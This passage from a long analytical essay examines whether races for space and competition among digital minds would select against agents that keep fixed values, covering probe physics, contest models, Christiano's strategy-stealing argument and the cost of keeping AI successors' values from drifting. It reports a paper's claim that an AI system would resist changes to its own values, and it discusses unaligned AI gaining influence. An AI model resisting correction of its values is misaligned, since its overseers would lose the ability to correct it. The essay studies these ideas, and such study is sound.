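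The probe also has to stop, and if it brakes with its own engine, carrying the braking fuel multiplies its launch mass. With a perfect engine that turned matter into light, the factor would be 3.7 at 0.87c and about 20 at 0.995c. With a fusion engine, it would be roughly 64,000 at 0.87c. Colonisers without near-perfect engines would therefore have to fly more slowly or brake another way, such as with a magnetic sail that drags against the thin gas between stars.

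Dust limits speed too. By Sandberg's formula, a probe is certain to survive a collision only if the grain's kinetic energy is less than the energy that holds the whole probe together. For a grain of 2.5 micrograms, which he considers a plausible common hazard, a 30-gram probe made of something as strong as diamond could safely travel at only about 0.13c. A 3.4-kilogram probe could reach 0.87c, and for a probe of several hundred tonnes this limit would hardly matter. Gas also heats the probe. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at a γ of about 12, though a long, thin probe could go much faster. Heavier shielding might raise these limits, but a probe already close to them gains little speed from extra fuel.

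Sending a probe to every star in the galaxy seems to require a tiny fraction of the galaxy's mass. Suppose each of the galaxy's 10 billion stars, by Sandberg's count, gets one probe with a 500-tonne payload, launched at 0.96c and slowed by a perfect engine. Fuel included, the fleet would take about two millionths of the mass of the Moon, or about four Moons if the probes braked with fusion engines. Sandberg calculates that the mass-energy of one solar system could send 5.4 × 10^19 kilograms of probes to each star in the galaxy at this speed. For the 10^22 stars of the reachable universe, the same arithmetic gives about 50 million kilograms each, although he prints a figure ten times smaller, apparently by mistake.

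Diverting even a small share of resources to values can lose a group a star, because the star goes to whoever arrives first, however narrow the margin. If two groups start together, know each other's plans and want the same targets, Sandberg's richer group copies the poorer one's probes and uses its extra resources to make them faster. Suppose one group reaches a γ of 10, and the other has spent a tenth of its resources on other things and reaches 9. Over 100,000 light-years, the second group arrives 119 years late. The disadvantage of keeping values is smaller in faster races. At a γ of 100 against 90, the second group would be just over a year late, which random delays might well hide.

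The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to a few good targets, but a richer group that anticipated this could do the same. Sandberg therefore expects secrecy and randomised plans to matter. Once both groups reached the highest speed that dust and heat allowed, neither could outrun the other, and the poorer one might gamble by launching early or using probes that would probably fail.

A weaker group could also start by collecting resources nearby, which in his example lets it overtake a stronger one on a 200-light-year trip. It must gather for between 7 and 40 years, since a shorter stay yields too little energy and a longer one gives away too much of a head start. Sandberg and a co-author had earlier estimated that making use of a new system's resources takes about 40 years, so the strategy would barely work at that distance, though it works much better over longer ones. He also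 says the stronger group made a strategic mistake, because it could have claimed the nearby stars first and then launched for the distant ones.

Colonisers can gather the energy for very fast probes from a surprisingly small region. The energy in a volume grows with the cube of its radius, so they need to harvest a radius only 464 times larger to raise γ from 2 to 100 million, where even the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang becomes a hazard. Sandberg concludes that powering the expansion uses a very small part of what the colonisers can reach, and that his calculations do not support the view that large-scale settlement wastes significant resources. He makes exceptions for colonisers who need vast numbers of probes to get any through a dangerous stretch of space, and for those already at the speed limit who might build extra probes, each with a small chance of success.

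### One or two hops, or hundreds

Hanson's colonists travel from star to star, and in his model's worked example they need 362 hops to cross the galaxy. Sandberg contrasts this with the plan he and Stuart Armstrong published in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), in which a civilisation uses a small fraction of one solar system to send a self-copying probe directly to every galaxy it can reach. Each probe then builds more, which go directly to the stars of that galaxy. Settlement takes two hops, so selection has almost no generations to act on. A lineage that lost a tenth of its numbers per hop would still have 81% of them at the end.

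The number of hops also limits how much a race can burn. Suppose colonists burn everything in each region as they leave it, and only the last ring they reach survives. If they fill a sphere in hops of equal length, the surviving share of its volume is

1 − (1 − 1/k)³

where k is the number of hops. With two hops, 87.5% survives. With ten it is 27%, and with 100 only 3%. Even this extreme behaviour would therefore waste little if colonists could fly most of the way at once.

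Armstrong and Sandberg did not design their plan for speed, and competition might favour a different one. An online critic argued that a probe sitting idle for most of its journey is wasteful, because it could collect matter on the way, copy itself in flight and arrive as a fleet that settled a whole galaxy at once. If such a fleet left 10,000 years after an idle probe and flew at the same speed, it would still take most of a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide. The critic expects societies in flight would then compete to go faster, burning whatever they met as fuel and leaving debris that latecomers would find hard to use.

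Another commenter replied that a probe would have to accelerate everything it picked up to its own speed, which would slow it down. Going from 0.99c to 0.999c also takes about three and a half times the kinetic energy but shortens a trip by only 0.9%, so a detour for fuel that added 1% to the journey would cancel the gain. This makes the scheme look doubtful, though the critic thought occasional stops would be enough to keep average speeds above 0.9c.

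Because the universe is expanding, even patient colonisers have a reason to stop on the way between galaxies. According to calculations Armstrong did for Sandberg, a probe launched once at half the speed of light loses speed relative to the galaxies around it and never gets farther than about 4 billion light-years. If it stopped every billion years to use local resources and accelerate again, it would reach about 7.5 billion light-years, which is 86% farther. For a probe launched at 80% of the speed of light, stopping adds about 60%. Stopping every billion years means perhaps a dozen generations, far fewer than Hanson's model needs.

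### Spending on numbers instead of speed

In 2026 several people debated this kind of race on the forum LessWrong. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, had said that colonising space looked like a tragedy of the commons, in which a side could win a larger share by burning more resources. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought that burning more would not help, because a civilisation could send an enormous number of probes at nearly maximum speed with a very small fraction of its resources. He said he held this view without having examined it seriously. Another participant agreed, noting that converting mass into energy takes time, so the frontier would probably be far away by the time a colony in the middle of the region had harvested its star.

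Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's future, once thought Hanson was probably right that an uncoordinated rush would waste most of the galaxy's resources. After looking into it over the previous year, he lowered that probability to about 30%. He pointed out that Hanson's papers never estimate what fraction of the total is lost. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* suggests a large loss by its title, but its model is compatible with a loss of less than a millionth, for example if colonists burned most of the starlight emitted during the race.

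Such a loss could be so small because stars release their energy slowly. The Sun turns about four million tonnes of mass into light every second, but in the 218,000 years that the frontier in the example from Hanson's model takes to cross the galaxy, this adds up to only about 15 billionths of the Sun's mass. Colonists could burn a large part of a star in that time only if they could extract its energy much faster than it shines, which Ord thought would be hard. He also cited the diminishing returns to speed and the extra shielding that higher speeds require. He thought colonists could probably reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops, though he was less sure about travel between galaxies.

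Dai answered that a side could use its resources for more colony ships, or for warships and escorts, instead of for more speed. If direct flights were impractical beyond perhaps ten times the usual distance between neighbouring galaxies, colonies in the middle would still have targets to fight over. If small black holes could turn a star's mass into energy quickly, those colonies would also have plenty of energy to use. This answer is close to the lottery-ticket exception that Sandberg had allowed.

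Dai also offered a small model of the incentive. Game theorists call a game in which parties spend effort to win a prize a contest, and in *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* the parties may be anything from individuals to nations. In Dai's contest, A and B each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. If A spends c_A from its half and B spends c_B, each wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to its spending. A ends up with

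U_A = 0.5 − c_A + c_A/(c_A + c_B)

As A spends more, its share of the second galaxy grows at the rate c_B/(c_A + c_B)² per unit spent. A stops when this rate falls to one, because spending more would then use up more than it gained. The two sides are alike, so they spend the same amount c, which gives 1/(4c) = 1 and c = 0.25. Each side uses up half of what it owned and finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had split the second galaxy without a fight, each would have finished with a whole galaxy. But if neither spent anything, either side could take the whole second galaxy by sending a single ship.

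With n players who each own 1/n of the first galaxy, the same reasoning gives

c = (n − 1)/n²

which is a fraction (n − 1)/n of each player's endowment.

| Players | Share of its endowment each player burns | Share of both galaxies burned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 90% | 45% |
| 100 | 99% | 49.5% |

The second galaxy survives in every row, so a single contest of this kind never destroys more than half of the total. Reusing ships would not reduce the loss, at least at first, because if each side could recover half of what it spent, it would send twice as much and lose the same amount.

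Dai's model assumes that spending buys territory in direct proportion, which Greenblatt denies. To represent the disagreement, let A's share of the territory be c_A^r/(c_A^r + c_B^r), where c_A and c_B are what each side spends and r measures how strongly extra spending affects the outcome. Two equal players then each burn a fraction r/2 of what they own. Dai's model is the case r = 1, where a player who spends twice as much as its rival gets 67% of the territory. If r were 0.1, the same player would get only 52%, and two equal players would each burn 5% of what they own. Sandberg's limits on speed suggest a low r for a race of pure speed. Nobody has a good estimate of r for fleets that fight over a system on arrival.

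The share wasted also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were 100 galaxies, Dai's two players would burn everything they owned, but that would be only 1% of the total. If it were a tenth of a galaxy, they would burn a twentieth of a galaxy between them. With two players, the loss peaks at a third of the total, when the prize is twice what they hold together. Waste is therefore worst when colonies fight repeatedly over prizes about as large as their own holdings, as they would in a long chain of short hops. In the two-step plan, a single solar system competes for whole galaxies, so even burning all of it would waste very little of the total.

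Fighting could also continue after settlement. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably seize a claimed star, because the defenders could destroy its resources. He admits that this would not deter an invader who wanted something other than resources. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space warfare mostly favours defenders at perhaps 80%, and guessed that unrestrained Locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20% on average. This estimate treats every case in which attackers have the advantage as a total loss, which is more pessimistic than Dai's model. Ord thought that resource-intensive battles for each new system could well lead to extreme waste, but that nobody yet had strong arguments either way.

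Colonists could also waste resources without fighting, by using them too soon. A given amount of energy supports more computation at lower temperatures, and the universe will keep cooling for a very long time. Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources too early could reduce what they achieve by a factor of 10^30. Colonists who feared a rival might still use up their stars early to keep the rival from taking them. Once colonies were far apart, nobody could enforce an agreement to wait unless the colonists had settled the rules before leaving.

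## Whether agents with fixed values can imitate the fastest growers

Shulman's probes expand like Locusts and postpone creating good lives. The same strategy is a possible response to all the other scenarios. An agent that cares about the far future has reason to save, copy itself and expand as fast as any other, whatever it wants to do with the resources it gains. If all such agents behave alike during the race, competition doesn't select among their final values.

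The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in a 2013 blog post, *Why might the future be good?* Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. The first would be foolish to start making people happy while the second spread unchecked. It would gather resources too, or join with others to contain its rival, and use its share to make people happy later.

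Evolution seems to have selected among values in the past, and Christiano gives two reasons why. Animals do not plan towards distant goals, so the ones that spread were those whose immediate urges happened to help them multiply. People can plan, but they cannot reliably pass on their values. For example, a foundation meant to outlast its founder has to hire staff, and its aims drift back towards those of the people it can hire. Christiano thinks neither reason would apply to systems that could plan far ahead and build successors that shared their goals.

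Christiano still expects selection to favour some agents, writing that "what natural selection selects for is patience". Patient investors accumulate more wealth, and people who care about the next century use their political influence to shape it. Preferences about one's own near future would gradually lose influence, which would be a large change in final values because most of what people want today is of that kind. His reply therefore allows competition to select for patience, but not among the goals that patient agents have for the long run.

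### How markets reward patience

Economists have studied a similar process among investors. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) surveys the results, starting with Blume and Easley's 1992 paper, which Hanson cites. In that paper, each trader follows a rule for how much wealth to save and how to divide the savings among assets. If exactly one trader has the rule with the highest expected growth in its share of wealth, that trader ends up with all the wealth. One such rule is to save at the highest rate in the market and bet on each outcome in proportion to its true probability. A rational trader whose attitude to risk leads to a different rule can lose to an irrational one.

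Attitudes to risk stop mattering when markets are complete and the economy's total output is bounded. If the same chances apply independently in every period, each trader's prospects depend on the score

ln β − Σ p_s·ln(p_s / q_s)

where β is the trader's discount factor, p_s is the true probability of outcome s, and q_s is the probability the trader assigns to it. The first term measures impatience and the second measures error. Only traders with the highest score survive. The table scores four traders who bet on a fair coin once per period.

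| Trader | Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and accurate | 0.99 | 50% | −0.010 |
| Less patient, accurate | 0.98 | 50% | −0.020 |
| Patient, mistaken | 0.99 | 60% | −0.030 |
| Impatient, accurate | 0.96 | 50% | −0.041 |

The mistaken trader outlasts the impatient one but loses to the other two. The trader is almost certain that about 60% of a long run of tosses will be heads, so it willingly sells its claims on futures in which only half are, and one of those futures is what actually happens.

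The score ignores what a trader wants wealth for, so it favours no particular end. But every trader in these models spends something, and a rival that wanted only growth would spend nothing. If both earned the same return, a trader that spent even 1% of its wealth each year would keep falling further behind, as value-keepers with a 1% penalty do in a full world. Patience therefore protects an agent's final value only while the agent hardly acts on it.

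The result also depends on whether markets are complete. When they are incomplete, traders who are irrationally optimistic about an asset can bid its price so high that traders with accurate beliefs choose to consume more now and eventually vanish. According to Blume and Easley's survey, Dutta and Radner showed that firms that maximise expected dividends keep only a limited reserve in the business, so a string of losses eventually bankrupts them.

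A more serious limitation for these scenarios is that the traders have no successors. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, assume a fixed set of traders who live forever, and warn that their models are not biological because nothing in them corresponds to genetic transmission. The theory shows that patient agents can hold on to wealth, but it assumes that their values stay fixed.

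### Patient fanatics

Selection for patience would help a patient tyrant as much as a patient humanitarian. This is one of several objections by Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing severe suffering in the future. Crawford divides Christiano's argument into three premises and disputes each one:

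1. People who care most about the future will have the most influence over it.
2. Their values are only modestly worse than Christiano's, judged by Christiano's own values.
3. If both of these are true, the future will be good.

To examine the second premise, he models how groups spread through a population. If x is a group's share, f is the rate at which it spreads and f̄ is the average rate for everyone, then

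dx/dt = x·(f − f̄)

so a group gains ground whenever it spreads faster than average. Suppose 1% of people care about the far future and share Christiano's values, while everyone else cares only about the short term. If the first group spreads 50% faster per year, it makes up 60% of the population after ten years. With a 10% advantage, Crawford says it would reach 5% within seven years, but his equation gives about 17 years if the others spread at a rate of 1. Either way, Christiano's side wins eventually.

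Crawford then adds fanatics, who also care about the far future but want something Christiano would find terrible. They start at 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for people who share Christiano's values and 1 for everyone else.

| Time | Share Christiano's values | Fanatics | Short-term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 4.4% | 88.9% |
| 8 | 19.9% | 44.0% | 36.1% |
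| 12 | 11.7% | 85.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | under 0.01% |

Christiano's allies do well for a while because they replace people who do not plan ahead. They then shrink because the only rivals left spread faster.

Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage permanently. In another of his examples, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading quickly and do badly the rest of the time. A steady group that starts with 5% of the population overtakes them all and, by his equation, holds about 95% after one full round. His historical cases, which include Nazism and Maoism, fit this example better than the first. These movements spread quickly in times of fear and crisis, but the Nazi regime lasted only 12 years. He claims only that nobody knows which group will spread fastest in the long run. That seems right, and it is enough to undermine confidence in the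 second premise.

He objects to the first premise on the grounds that someone who cares about billions of future lives, and knows how uncertain the consequences are, will hesitate before doing anything drastic or irreversible, while someone with short-term aims may reshape institutions for personal advantage and affect the distant future by accident. Christiano's plan partly answers this objection, because people can gather resources before deciding what to use them for. But the quickest ways to gather resources may be risky, and an agent that avoids them will not keep up.

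Crawford also rejects the third premise. Even if people who shared Christiano's values had sole control, they might fail to build AI systems that shared those values, or they might realise on reflection that they had wanted the wrong things.

### When strategies can be copied

Christiano (2019) later stated the idea more carefully in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The name comes from a game theory argument that, in some symmetrical games, the first player can always do at least as well as the second by adopting whatever strategy the second would have used. Christiano applies this idea to a world that contains unaligned AI systems, whose goals are not the ones people wanted them to have. He assumes that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that wins a similar amount of flexible influence,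 meaning influence that people can later use for whatever they turn out to want.

He meant this as a premise for other arguments, and he lists many ways it could fail. Some of the problems below come from the post and others from the comments under it, where Wei Dai was his main critic.

- People may not know how to build AI systems that are both capable and faithful, in which case they have nothing to copy a powerful rival's strategy with.
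- People may care too little about the long term. Christiano expects this to give unaligned systems a one-time advantage and leave the later dynamics unchanged. Dai replied that a one-time advantage could still cost much of the value of the universe.
- People may hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seems a good idea at the time. Christiano raised this himself in answer to Dai.
- Time may be short. Dai pointed out that winning a fair share of influence might not be enough if what matters most has to happen early.
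- One side's gain may not be the other's loss, as in a war that destroys what both sides want.
- People may care about how they win as well as what they win.

Dai has since illustrated the problem of mutual loss with a small game. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and joint ruin at 0. B values A's victory at 0, but A values B's victory at 2. A moves first and can surrender, press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both, or pass the button to B, who then has the same choices. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

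If B gets the button, it will press, because a 60% chance of 3 is worth 1.8 and passing is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this. For A, pressing is worth 1.8, passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. No one takes any risk, and B gets everything. A could have copied B's willingness to press, but only by accepting a result it considers worse. A loses the future because it is tolerant and fears ruin, even though it reasons perfectly and is as strong as B.

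Ryan Greenblatt thinks such cases matter less for people whose goals concern the distant future, because they mostly want resources, and a larger share for one side means a roughly equal loss for the other. That holds only if the contest leaves most of the resources intact. He also accepts that copying a ruthless rival might require unpleasant measures, such as living in a sealed bunker and avoiding most outside ideas for fear of manipulation.

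### The one thing a value-keeping agent cannot copy

An agent with fixed values can copy anything a rival does for the sake of growth. It can save as much, launch as early and work as hard. But it cannot copy the rival's willingness to count any thriving successor as a success, whatever that successor wants. The agent counts only successors that keep its values, and if it dropped that condition, it would have given up the values it was trying to protect.

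The cost of this difference has an upper limit. Suppose a fraction q of unchecked successors lose the original values in each generation, and that checks which prevent this use up a fraction c of the resources for growth. If the indifferent rival multiplies by G per generation, a value-keeper that checks multiplies by G(1 − c). One that copies its rival exactly and skips the checks has just as many successors, but the number that share its values multiplies by G(1 − q). It can choose whichever loss is smaller, so its penalty is

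min(c, q)

If checking successors would use 3% of an agent's resources and only 1% of unchecked successors would change their values, the agent should skip the checks and accept that loss. A rival that doesn't care whether its successors keep its values has a large advantage only where unchecked successors often change their values and checks use a lot of resources.

The forum post "Will Values and Competition Decouple?" argues that competition might go on shaping values indefinitely. It grants that sophisticated agents could see that acting on their values now would put them at a disadvantage, and could imitate stronger competitors instead. But it argues that agents that are happy for any successor to hold power can more freely experiment with new kinds of successor and spread copies of themselves. The post gives at least a 30% probability that competition will keep shaping values indefinitely.

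A second pressure favours faithfulness, because agents with more faithful successors leave more descendants like themselves. The writer therefore expects selection to favour an intermediate degree of faithfulness that depends on the surroundings. It would be lower near a frontier, where unclaimed resources reward reckless expansion and unfamiliar designs are hard to check. Agents have less to gain from haste in a settled region with a fixed supply of resources.

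The post's historical evidence is suggestive at best. Some colonies that broke away from their parent countries became very influential, and the writer counts this as a success for the parents' recklessness. But it is a success only if a parent country is content with descendants that share some of its language and customs. The writer also observes that the most powerful societies today don't police their members' beliefs most strictly. But open societies differ from strict ones in many ways, so their success may have little to do with letting values change.

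If the argument is right, an agent that plans to compete now and serve its values later must keep its purpose through as much change as life on Earth has undergone so far. A commenter on Christiano's 2013 post raised a similar worry that any far-sighted planner with stable values that people could build in time might be too inefficient to survive against other designs. Christiano had said earlier in the exchange that a competitor unable to reason about the future seemed weak in the long run, but that does not settle how a far-sighted planner would fare against equally far-sighted rivals that let their values change. He was less sure that human values would survive the transition to machine intelligence intact, and was more than 50% but less than 90% confident that people would handle it.

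According to the forum post, one consolation is that if competition kept reshaping values, it would also prevent any system from imposing one arbitrary goal on the universe forever. The writer compares the likely winners to an alien species and guesses, without giving a calculation, that a future under them would be worth a tenth as much as one under human control.

### Whether postponed values are ever acted on

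Even an agent that keeps its values perfectly has to stop postponing them at some point. Suppose its wealth multiplies by G in each period, it values every unit spent equally, and it has a chance q per period of losing either its wealth or its purpose. Waiting one more period is worthwhile if

(1 − q)·G > 1

With growth of 5% and a 1% chance of loss, the left side is about 1.04, so the agent waits. It faces the same choice next period and waits again. It begins to spend only when growth falls to about 1%.

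Growth has to slow eventually, so the agent would not wait forever. But at 5% per period, growing from a single atom to the observable universe takes 266 doublings, or about 3,800 periods, and the chance of avoiding a 1% risk per period for that long is about 3 in 10^17. The agent would still think it right to wait at every step, because its potential resources grow faster than its chance of success falls. This plan maximises the resources the agent can expect to spend on its values, but makes it almost certain to spend nothing on them. An agent could avoid this by spreading the risk over many separate copies. A few would probably survive with their values intact, holding a tiny fraction of a very large total.

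Postponement also makes drift in values harder to notice. While the race lasts, an agent that intends to build concert halls in a million years behaves exactly like one that has forgotten the intention, so competition removes neither. In a lineage that depended on music every day, somebody would notice if a copy stopped caring about it.

Christiano admits that human organisations provide some discouraging evidence. Organisations that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while those that expand as a means to other goals find it hard to do so without compromising their values. He hopes that this reflects human limitations that better planners would not share.

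In 2004, Bostrom considered a version of the plan in which agents invest in unappealing but profitable ventures and later spend the returns on worthwhile lives. He gave three reasons to doubt that individuals in a free market would make it work. The first two were theft and the gradual conversion of value-keepers. The third was that many people might want worthwhile lives to exist in the distant future without wanting to pay for them. Suppose each of a million people values that outcome at 100 units, and a payment of 1 unit from everybody would secure it. Each payment raises the chance of success by a millionth, so it is worth only 0.0001 units to the person who makes it. Nobody pays, although everyone would gain 99 units if they all did. The problem is smaller for agents who care about their own descendants, since nobody else will provide for them.

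Bostrom considers it a loss when agents suppress their inclinations indefinitely or give up worthwhile activities because they foresee defeat, but agents following Christiano's plan would do much the same. If every far-sighted agent followed the plan, music and leisure that did not raise output could disappear at the start of the race, while everyone still valued them.

An agent that imitates the fastest growers can act on its values later only if the competitive pressure ends. In a race for stars, the pressure could end when there is nothing left within reach to claim, provided the winners can hold what they have. In a full world with insecure property, the agent would have to keep waiting for as long as it had neighbours, because using resources for its values would make it weaker than neighbours who did not.

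## What it costs to keep successors' values unchanged

An agent that races now and serves its values later needs successors that still hold those values when the race ends. It can spend resources checking its successors or leave them unchecked and let their values drift. Its penalty is the smaller of the two losses, but descriptions of these scenarios seldom include an estimate of either.

The resources an agent needs to keep its successors' values unchanged depend mostly on the kind of change it has to prevent. Accidental copying errors can be found by comparing the copy with the original. Learning, training and redesign change a successor on purpose, so the same comparison shows only that the successor is different, as expected.

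### Copying exactly

Copying errors seem to be the easier kind of change to prevent, since Bostrom and Shulman both expect them to be negligible for digital minds. Bostrom adds that designers of tiny self-copying machines could encrypt the control systems so that almost any random change would break the machine instead of producing a working variant.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, would make it possible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that pursue them for millions or even trillions of years.

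In the discussion of *AGI and lock in*, a reader asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, intact for a billion years. The reply, apparently from one of the three authors, began with the failure rate of ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 × 10^-11 per bit per day. Suppose a computer stores each bit N times and once a day resets all N copies to whatever value the majority holds. An error then survives only if more than half the copies flip on the same day. With five copies, three must flip, and the chance of that for any one bit is about

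10 × (1.5 × 10^-11)³

or 3 × 10^-32 per day. The table gives the expected number of errors in the whole petabyte and extends the same arithmetic to seven copies and a trillion years.

| Copies of each bit | Errors after a billion years | Errors after a trillion years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 2 million | about 2 billion |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 5 × 10^-15 | 5 × 10^-12 |

Two more copies of each bit are more than enough for a thousand times as many years. The reply then added backups at five sites in case of accidents such as earthquakes, bringing storage to 25 times the original. If each site had a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day, and engineers restored it within a day, the chance of all five ever failing together in a billion years would be about 0.04%.

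These figures come from multiplying small probabilities together, so they hold only if the failures are independent. A war could destroy all five sites at once, and so could a faulty repair program installed at each.

Keeping 25 copies makes 96% of the storage redundant, and the reader asked whether this would weaken a civilisation against its rivals. The reply was that it would if the civilisation needed 25 copies of every bit it ever handled, but that protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would take little extra storage. If those files made up a millionth of all stored data, the extra copies would increase total storage by only 0.0024%.

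An indifferent rival would probably spend resources on much of this protection too, and spending that both sides share does not affect the gap between them. The reply compared random errors to cancer, which seldom helps an organism reproduce. Errors might be more likely to split a coordinated civilisation into squabbling factions than to change its values smoothly, and even a civilisation that cared only about growth would want to avoid such a split.

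### Changes that come from learning

Exact copying prevents learning from changing a mind's values only if the mind stores them separately from everything else it knows. Finnveden and colleagues consider a system whose goals are in a separate file. Storing that file with enough redundancy could keep the goals stable while the system learned freely. Humans instead seem to store their values in heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, which new experiences can change.

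In *Shulman On Superorgs* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that a large mind's values separate easily from its other parts. When the parts adapt to different local circumstances, he argues, their values may diverge too, and finding and removing the differences might be quite expensive. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) predicts that any worthwhile AGI design will eventually modify its own goals, and calls it unrealistic to rely on components that nobody can change. It also doubts that having several AI systems watch one another would work at or above human level, though it describes this doubt as a strong feeling.

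*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that an AI system's values would by default become permanent, because any change would work against its current values and the system would resist it. But the same paper warns that a system may build more powerful successors whose goals deviate from its original ones. Preventing that drift could still take a lot of resources, however strong the system's motive, and a system that could not predict its successor's values might fail however hard it tried.

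A 2026 paper on the economics of AI offers a way to connect the two kinds of change. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines drift sensitivity, written η, as the rate at which an AI system's alignment with its owner's intentions deteriorates per unit of capability that nobody has verified. If each generation adds an amount u of unverified capability, the fraction of successors that drift is roughly

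ε = η·u

as long as the result is small. An exact copy adds no capability, so u is zero and so is ε. A successor with new senses, new skills and a rebuilt memory might add a great deal.

According to the paper, drift sensitivity is effectively higher when AI systems with similar designs audit each other, because they share blind spots. Shared blind spots could also weaken what Bostrom calls a safety pact. Before an emulation modifies itself, it appoints a trusted agent, perhaps its own unmodified copy, with authority to reverse any change the emulation would not have approved of beforehand. The copy has the right values for this role, but it may overlook whatever the original would have overlooked.

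### Which scenarios need successors to change

In his race for the stars, Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving, so a lineage could send the same seed design, with the same instructions, on every hop. The race does not depend on learned change. Selection could still act on differences among the colonists who set out, and a lineage that kept its values would still have to compete with indifferent ones, but its own branches would not become indifferent along the way.

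A commenter on Shulman's blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, thought that colonists who fell behind the frontier would surely do research and beam the results forward by laser. A seed that refused every improvement would gradually fall behind seeds that accepted them, but it might not need to refuse them all. Colonists can test a better engine by flying it, and a new engine does not change what they want. The risk to their values would come from improvements to the minds that run the colony.

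Hanson's emulation economy also starts with exact copies. Learned changes become important later, as copies train for different jobs and engineers find more ways to alter them.

In Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, competitors keep replacing parts of their own minds with modules. The danger to their values presumably varies with the module. A mind that bought a better arithmetic module would probably want the same things afterwards, but an executive module that manages its goals could completely change how it behaves.

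### Whether to check

Suppose that checking descendants' values uses up a fraction k of what each generation could otherwise have produced, and that without checks a fraction ε of descendants drift from the original values in each generation. A lineage that checks, one that doesn't, and an indifferent rival all start at the same size. After n generations, the checking lineage is (1 − k)^n times the size of the rival, and all its members have the original values. The unchecked lineage is as large as the rival, but only a fraction (1 − ε)^n of its members still have those values.

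The table shows the result for k = 1%, ε = 2% and 100 generations.

| Policy | Size compared with the rival | Members with the original values, compared with the rival's size | Share of the two lineages' total with the original values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every generation | 37% | 37% | 27% |
| Never check | 100% | 13% | 7% |

An agent that cares only about descendants with its own values should therefore check whenever k is less than ε. It ends up with nearly three times as many such descendants as it would have without checking, but its share of the total still falls from half to about 27%, and will keep falling as long as the contest lasts.

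The argument from rational choice thus concerns which policy leaves an agent with the most of what it wants, while the argument from selection concerns which kind of agent becomes common. An agent can make the best available choice in every generation and still dwindle. The prospect of dwindling doesn't give it a reason to stop checking, because in the example stopping would cut its share from 27% to 7%.

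Checks that miss some of the drift can still be worthwhile. If they reduce drift from 2% to 0.5% per generation, the checking lineage's faithful members end up equal to 22% of the rival's size. If they reduce it only to 1.5%, the figure is 8%, and the lineage would have done better without the checks.

The choice also changes if the agent places some value on descendants who have drifted. Parents whose grandchildren love different music and vote for a different party seldom regard the family line as lost. Suppose a drifted descendant is worth a fraction a of a faithful one. Skipping the checks then leaves the agent better off if

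a + (1 − a)·(1 − ε)^n > (1 − k)^n

In the example, this holds whenever a is above about 0.27. The unchecked lineage never shrinks, so even a moderately tolerant agent would prefer many changed descendants to fewer unchanged ones. But the calculation treats all changed descendants as equally good. If later generations kept moving away from the original values, a would fall over time and the case for skipping the checks would weaken.

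### How large the loss has to be

For any given contest, one can ask how large the smaller of k and ε must be to do serious damage. Take two lineages that start equal, and suppose the value-keeping one falls from half of the total to a tenth. Its size relative to the rival must then have fallen to a ninth, so the loss per generation is

p = 1 − (1/9)^(1/n)

where n is the number of generations.

| Contest | Generations | Loss per generation that reduces a half to a tenth |
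|---|---|---|
| Direct flights to other galaxies and then to their stars | 2 | 67% |
| Emulation economy lasting two years, new designs every month | 24 | 9% |
| Star-to-star race across the galaxy | 362 | 0.6% |
| Emulation economy lasting two years, new designs every day | 730 | 0.3% |
| Full world in which designs keep changing | 1,000,000 | 0.0002% |

In the first and third rows, a seed can keep the same design throughout, so keeping its values could slow it by little more than the tiny amount Shulman estimated. However, small delays matter more in a long race than this table suggests.

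The fast emulation economy and the full world are more dangerous because both combine many generations with minds that keep changing. Even a small check might then take more than 0.3% or 0.0002%. An agent in a full world would have to reduce its loss almost to nothing or stop changing its designs.

Vetting takes less labor per worker if an agent checks a design once and then copies it many times. Suppose vetting a newly trained mind takes the equivalent of 100 worker-years, and a million copies each work for a year before a better version replaces them. Vetting then uses 0.01% of their output. With only a thousand copies, it would use 10%.

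None of these figures include what an agent loses by acting on its values. Schaeffer (2025), *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, lists this loss separately as an "alignment tax" in his notes on Carlsmith's talk. A mind that refuses to lie would bear it even if checking its successors took no resources.

### Clans of copies that accept deletion

Selection might even favour agents whose successors keep the same values. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He calls such a group a superorganism, by analogy with an ant colony.

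The members' willingness to die makes the group productive. It can save a worker's state at a moment of peak concentration, load a copy whenever a short task comes up, delete the copy afterward, and run a fresh one on the same hardware. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group can also try different training methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest.

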